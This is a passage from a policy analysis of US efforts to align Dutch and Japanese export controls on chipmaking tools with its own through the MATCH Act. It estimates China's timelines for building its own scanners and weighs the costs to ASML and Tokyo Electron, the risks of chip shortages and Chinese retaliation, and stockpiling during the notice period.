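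The AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese machines could make advanced chips by comparing them with ASML's past products. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 scanner to be similar to ASML's 2007 machines. After 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a scanner capable of 7-nanometer production, and TSMC took 11 years to begin that production. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033–2036 for 7-nanometer production with Chinese scanners. Another method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032–2038. The project also compared the Shenzhen EUV prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which gives 2037–2039 for 5-nanometer production.

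This method may overestimate how long Chinese immersion scanners will take to be ready. No chipmaker could make 7-nanometer chips in 2007, so ASML spent part of its 11 years waiting for the rest of the industry. SMIC already has a 7-nanometer process and knows what a scanner must do. Chinese engineers can also study ASML's machines, hire its former employees and use AI to write software and run simulations. But ASML had the world's best suppliers of optics and lasers, and worked with more experienced chipmakers.

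UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right about immersion scanners. Aishengna could be making scanners in quantity for 28-nanometer chips by 2028–2031, but SMIC might not trust them with the hardest 7-nanometer layers until the early or middle 2030s, though it could use them for easier layers sooner.

EUV will probably take longer. The Shenzhen machine could produce its first chip around 2030, but The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, who doubts that China can develop a high-volume machine within ten years. The late 2030s are a reasonable central estimate for volume production. This estimate is less certain than the one for immersion because only ASML has ever built EUV machines for volume production.

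## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to join, and what it would cost

An American ban alone can't keep immersion scanners out of China, because no American company makes them. China buys them from ASML and could buy more from Nikon. Japanese companies can also supply substitutes for many of the tools that American companies make. Tokyo Electron, for example, competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. The Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that wants stricter controls, complains in its *STATEMENT* that Dutch and Japanese companies can already sell and service tools in China where American companies can't.

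If only the Netherlands joined, China could still buy immersion scanners from Japan's Nikon, though fewer than ASML could supply. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML ships about 90% of the world's immersion scanners. If the 129 it shipped in 2024 were 90% of the total, its competitors shipped about 14. Nine are enough to print 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month. Nikon has had trouble getting its scanners into advanced fabs, but a Chinese fab that couldn't buy from ASML would have a strong reason to try them.

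### Agreement or compulsion

Washington can persuade allied governments to adopt matching rules, or it can apply American law to their companies.

The United States has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan before, but slowly. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023, three months after the broad American rules of October 2022. The Dutch did not require licenses for the NXT:1980, the scanner China buys most, until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute describes the delay as a two-year window in which Chinese companies could stockpile.

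Compulsion would use the foreign direct product rule, from which the Netherlands and Japan are now exempt. For an ASML scanner it would work like this:

1. BIS ends the exemption for tools shipped from the Netherlands.
2. The scanner now falls under American rules, because its light source comes from Cymer in California and its electronics contain chips made with American machines.
3. ASML has to ask BIS for a license to ship the scanner to China, and BIS refuses.
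4. If ASML ships it anyway, the United States can fine the company or restrict its access to American parts.

Switching to a laser from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor, probably wouldn't free ASML from the rule, because the chips in the scanner's electronics would still bring it under American law. ASML also needs Cymer's products for the scanners it sells everywhere else, so it would probably comply even if the Dutch government objected.

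The American Enterprise Institute recommends this step only as a last resort. It expects deep friction with the Netherlands and probably retaliation from China.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act combines the two routes by giving allies a deadline to act before the United States does. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced similar bills in the US House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and the US Senate, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, then offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

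| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
| Tools covered across China | All immersion scanners; tools for through-silicon vias; low-temperature etching; cobalt deposition; tools that already need a license for all of China | Scanners and other tools defined by export codes; tools that already need a license for all of China, if officials presume they will refuse it |
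| Fabs and companies cut off | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their affiliates; other Chinese fabs making advanced chips; all Chinese toolmakers | Fabs making advanced chips; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where American rules already restrict them; all Chinese toolmakers |
| Licenses for sales | Officials refuse them | Officials presume they will refuse them |
| Licenses for servicing | Officials refuse them | No stated policy |
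| Expiry | None | After five years |

The original House bill has the same deadlines as the Senate bill and also bars licenses for servicing, but it expires after five years. All three texts exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as South Korean memory makers.

Officials would add to the list any tool or component that no Chinese company makes both in large volume and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. The Senate bill defines large volume as 75% of demand from China and the other countries it targets. Under the House substitute, officials would also consider light sources, optics, lasers and some power supplies for etching and deposition machines.

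Two provisions matter more for Ascend than the ban on scanners. The bills would cover Japanese tools for through-silicon vias if the American equivalents already need a license, which would close one of the main gaps in the controls on HBM. They would also treat every Chinese toolmaker's factory like an advanced fab, so Japanese suppliers could no longer freely sell parts to companies such as Naura and Aishengna.

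The versions differ sharply on servicing. Under the Senate bill, officials would refuse licenses to service any equipment at the listed companies' fabs, or to service immersion scanners anywhere else in China except at the exempt foreign-owned fabs. As a result, a fab that makes older chips could not keep ASML's support and then pass spare parts to SMIC.

The House substitute requires a license for servicing but doesn't tell officials to refuse it. A reporting clause says that governments should review servicing applications "under the same standard," but doesn't make clear whether that means the presumption of refusal that applies to sales. BIS could therefore allow most maintenance or stop nearly all of it. In practice the administration would decide, and it has already suspended its own affiliates rule to preserve the trade truce with China.

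If an allied country misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to its exports. It can do this by claiming jurisdiction over the tools, by restricting how companies use American components or, under the House substitute, by clarifying General Prohibition 10. These controls would apply only to countries that had not adopted equivalent rules, and officials could lift them once a country did. The House substitute also requires letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining their obligations and the penalties, so the executives could not claim ignorance.

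Allies would have some freedom in how they restrict exports, as long as their controls have "the same practical effect" as the American rules. The Dutch government, for example, could refuse export licenses under its own law.

### The act's status in the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on April 22, 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). An anonymous explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, gives the vote as 36 to 8. Supporters then attached the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

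On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might still be left out of the defense bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it was too broad and needed amendments that Congress might not finish by the end of the year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included the act (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

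The act had not become law as of December 9. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defense bill that day, and both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If Congress combined the bill with government funding, a dispute over the funding could delay passage until 2027.

McGuire told Reuters that the version in the defense bill is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Techkoll, citing the *South China Morning Post*, adds that it would press allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese fabs. That is weaker than refusing every license, so the Senate's original ban on servicing may have been dropped.

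### Objections from the allies

The Dutch object to the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements already exist (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). He also said Europe must be able to determine its own economic future. His government told Politico that the act's reach over ASML is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The government formally rejected the proposal in November, citing sovereignty and economic risks to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

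Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen made the same case in Beijing on November 25. He opposed unilateral measures that reach beyond a country's borders and said the Netherlands must decide its own export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Five days later, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed."

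Jetten's claim that the act is unnecessary is hard to defend if the aim is to keep immersion scanners out of China. China bought about 89 NXT:1980i machines in 2025 under the existing rules. His claim about sovereignty is stronger, because the act would let American officials judge whether Dutch policy was strict enough and override it if not.

Jetten's government, which is cooperating with Berlin, Paris and the European Commission, is also preparing for the act to pass. If it does, the Dutch plan to ask the United States not to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Under the April texts, Washington would have little room to agree. Officials could extend the deadline once, but only if the ally was already taking concrete steps to comply. After that, they could approve individual licenses, which would be much easier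 under the House substitute than under the Senate bill.

ASML calls the restrictions counterproductive, and its chief executive expects other companies to take over its servicing work in China.

Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to resist. IO+ lists Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that could lose business. Japan's earlier conduct may be the best guide to its position. It reportedly lobbied to keep CXMT off the Entity List, and it has often adopted American controls late or not at all. The act's ban on supplying Chinese toolmakers may cost Japan the most, since Japanese companies make many of the parts those toolmakers buy.

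Beijing also presents the act as an attack on the allies' sovereignty. People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, accuses Washington of using domestic law to dictate other countries' policies and predicts that the United States will alienate its allies while China builds up its own industry. China has an obvious interest in dividing the allies, but Dutch and EU officials make much the same complaint about American reach.

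### The sponsors' replies

The sponsors answer that the present arrangement is already unfair to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts said that US restrictions are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last," according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. This is a good argument for equal rules, but relaxing the American rules would also make them equal.

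Critics of Washington also complain about Nvidia's sales to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes that Nvidia won permission to sell advanced chips there in return for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. The defense bill would partly address this complaint by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to Faisal, Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. Dutch officials can therefore ask why ASML should give up sales of older scanners while Nvidia can still sell some chips to China.

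On sovereignty, the sponsors emphasize diplomacy. The Senate bill describes an agreement with allies as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and directs officials to consider positive incentives, but it doesn't name any or provide money for them. An ally that expects to lose billions in sales has little reason to sign except to avoid being forced to comply.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, says ASML would eventually lose the Chinese market anyway. He expects Beijing to use ASML's scanners to build its own industry and then push the company out. China's rule that fabs buy half their equipment from domestic suppliers supports this prediction, but ASML probably has several years of good sales left, since UBS doesn't expect Chinese immersion scanners in high volume before 2028–2031.

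The sponsors also argue that only countrywide rules are enforceable. In February 2026 Moolenaar and Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a letter making this point, IBS Electronics reports. Before inspecting a fab, American officials have to give notice and coordinate with Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months. In that time the fab can move a tool or change what it makes.

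Mast has gone further, saying that without the restricted tools China "can't make their own chips." This is too strong, because the hundreds of immersion scanners already in China would keep working for some time even if the act passed, and probably for years if the final text allowed most servicing.

### What toolmakers would lose

ASML depends on China much less than it did in 2024, when Chinese customers provided 36% of its revenue. The share is now about a fifth, according to IO+. Estimates of what the act could cost the company vary depending on which losses are included.

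| Estimate | Yearly sales at risk | Share of ASML's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing in China, the figure IO+ says people usually cite | $1–1.5 billion | 3–4% |
| Morningstar, an investment research firm | €5–7 billion | 15–21% |
| All Chinese sales, highest estimate in IO+ | $9 billion | about 25% |

The percentages use ASML's 2025 revenue, which ABC News gives as €32.7 billion ($35.5 billion). Morningstar's range seems reasonable, since the 89 NXT:1980i scanners that China bought in 2025 would be worth $6.2 billion (€5.7 billion) at $70 million each. The highest estimate probably includes equipment that the act would not cover.

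Morningstar thinks demand is strong enough for ASML to redirect most of its lost Chinese sales to other customers. But this may take time, because China mostly buys older immersion scanners. Chipmakers elsewhere that can buy EUV machines may not want 89 more NXT:1980i scanners a year, though makers of memory and ordinary chips could take some of them.

The effect on research depends on how much of its lost Chinese sales ASML can redirect to other buyers. Suppose ASML loses €6 billion a year in Chinese sales and normally keeps half its revenue after production costs. If it found no other buyers, it would have €3 billion a year less for research, other expenses and profit. If it redirected 80% of the sales, the shortfall would be €600 million. Losing €3 billion a year could affect ASML's plans for new machines, but losing €600 million would be manageable for a company of its size.

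Tokyo Electron could lose a larger share of its revenue than ASML. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024. If half of those sales went to fabs the act covers, the company would lose 22% of its revenue, slightly more than the top of Morningstar's range for ASML.

American toolmakers would lose revenue too. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* puts Applied Materials, Lam and KLA's combined revenue from China at about $19 billion in 2025. That is an upper limit on their losses, because the act would still let them sell many tools to fabs that make older chips and don't belong to the listed companies. They would also benefit because their Dutch and Japanese competitors could no longer supply fabs that American companies can't.

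The House substitute further protects American companies by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls on them that allies don't match. This reduces the risk that American companies will lose sales to Japanese ones, but it could leave tools available to China if officials can neither reach an agreement with allies nor enforce American rules abroad.

### Shortages of ordinary chips

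The listed Chinese companies also make memory and older chips for ordinary products. YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026. If losing parts and servicing cut its output by a fifth, world supply would fall by about 3%. That would worsen the present memory shortage, although other manufacturers could make up some of the loss.

Older logic chips are a larger concern under the Senate bill, which covers all of SMIC's and Hua Hong's fabs. McGuire cites a forecast that China could make 47% of the world's older chips in 2027. If the covered fabs made half of China's older chips and lost a fifth of their output, world production of older chips would fall by almost 5%. Buyers in other countries would lose a smaller share of their supply if the missing chips were mainly ones that Chinese companies use.

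These losses could be worse if China gave priority to AI chips. The government could move working scanners and spare parts from older fabs to SMIC's advanced lines, so carmakers and appliance makers might run short of chips before Huawei did. The House substitute reduces this risk for Huawei's and Hua Hong's older fabs because, for those two companies, it covers only facilities that make advanced chips. It also lets BIS license repairs.

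### Chinese retaliation

Beijing could punish both companies and governments. In April 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures when it believes another country is unlawfully applying its laws beyond its borders, according to People's Daily Online. IO+ reports that companies could also face heavy penalties under decrees adopted this year if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had a contract to maintain a scanner in Shanghai and BIS refused a license, the company would have to break either US or Chinese law.

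China could also limit exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. Rare earths are the obvious candidate, because China dominates their processing and manufacturers use them in strong magnets for precision motors. A shortage of one small part could stop ASML from finishing a scanner worth tens of millions of dollars.

The cost would depend on how long a shortage lasted. ASML's sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, or about €2.7 billion a month. If Chinese restrictions stopped all its sales for just over two months, they would delay about €6 billion of revenue, roughly the midpoint of Morningstar's estimate of the Chinese sales ASML would lose in a year. ASML could recover much of this revenue by making the deliveries later, and its stocks of parts might prevent a complete stop. But China could apply the same restrictions to carmakers, defense companies and other toolmakers,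 so the total damage could far exceed ASML's lost sales in China.

China has had a reason not to retaliate, because it still needs ASML's machines and support. A complete ban would remove much of that reason. If a partial ban left ordinary chipmaking alone, Beijing could still lose access to those machines and support by retaliating.

The timing also increases the risk. The American affiliates rule is due to return on January 10, 2027, when the latest extension of the trade truce ends. If the MATCH Act became law in December, the United States and China would be about to decide what to do next. The administration could suspend the affiliates rule because BIS had written it, but it could not trade away the MATCH Act so easily, because the April texts require officials to act by a fixed date.

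### What the notice period would let China buy

A deadline of 150 days would give China five more months to buy scanners. The table compares two cases. In one, China keeps buying at its recent rate of about 90 a year. In the other, ASML sends all its immersion scanners to China, at its 2024 rate of 129 a year.

| Time before the ban | China's recent rate | ASML's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days (Senate bill) | 37 | 53 |
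| 240 days (Senate bill with extension, or House substitute) | 59 | 85 |
| 300 days (House substitute with extension) | 74 | 106 |

ASML is very unlikely to abandon its other customers, so its recent rate of sales to China is the better guide. At that rate, China could buy 37 scanners in 150 days, adding about 11% to the 343 ASML has delivered there. Those 37 could print more than 80,000 7-nanometer wafers a month if fabs had all the other equipment. The House substitute's longer deadline would let China buy another 22 scanners before any extension.

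These extra scanners would probably have little effect on Ascend output by 2028, because China already has enough. Extra spare parts would matter more. ASML can build only a limited number of scanners in five months, but a fab could stockpile large quantities of laser parts, sensors and optics in that time. If it stored enough for a year, a servicing ban would do much less damage in its first year, although the fab would still lose visits from ASML's engineers. HBM suppliers rushed shipments to China before the 2024 ban, which shows how quickly small items can be delivered.

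The April texts do little to prevent stockpiling. Officials must tell Congress what they have done to stop it only if they extend the deadline beyond the original 150 or 240 days.

BIS could avoid most stockpiling by ending the allies' exemption without notice, but this would seriously strain relations with them. Even a willing government could not change its own rules in time. In 2023 the Dutch government brought its rule into force two months after publishing it, and let ASML continue some deliveries for another four months. The United States would therefore be imposing controls from the first day, which is what Šefčovič objects to.

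Angering the allies could also weaken the controls. American law can probably stop ASML from shipping a scanner, but it is less effective against small parts that pass through several dealers. Washington needs help from Dutch, German and Japanese customs officers and investigators to stop those parts, and governments that feel coerced may give this work a low priority.

Pausing export licenses during the talks would be a better compromise than shortening the deadline. The NXT:1980 already needs a Dutch export license, so the Dutch government could stop approving new shipments without a new law. Japan could do the same for tools that already need its permission. Both governments would keep control over their own exports, and Washington could leave them the full 150 days to negotiate. The pause would have to cover spare parts as well as complete machines, and ASML would want assurance that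 Japanese competitors could not take its orders in the meantime.
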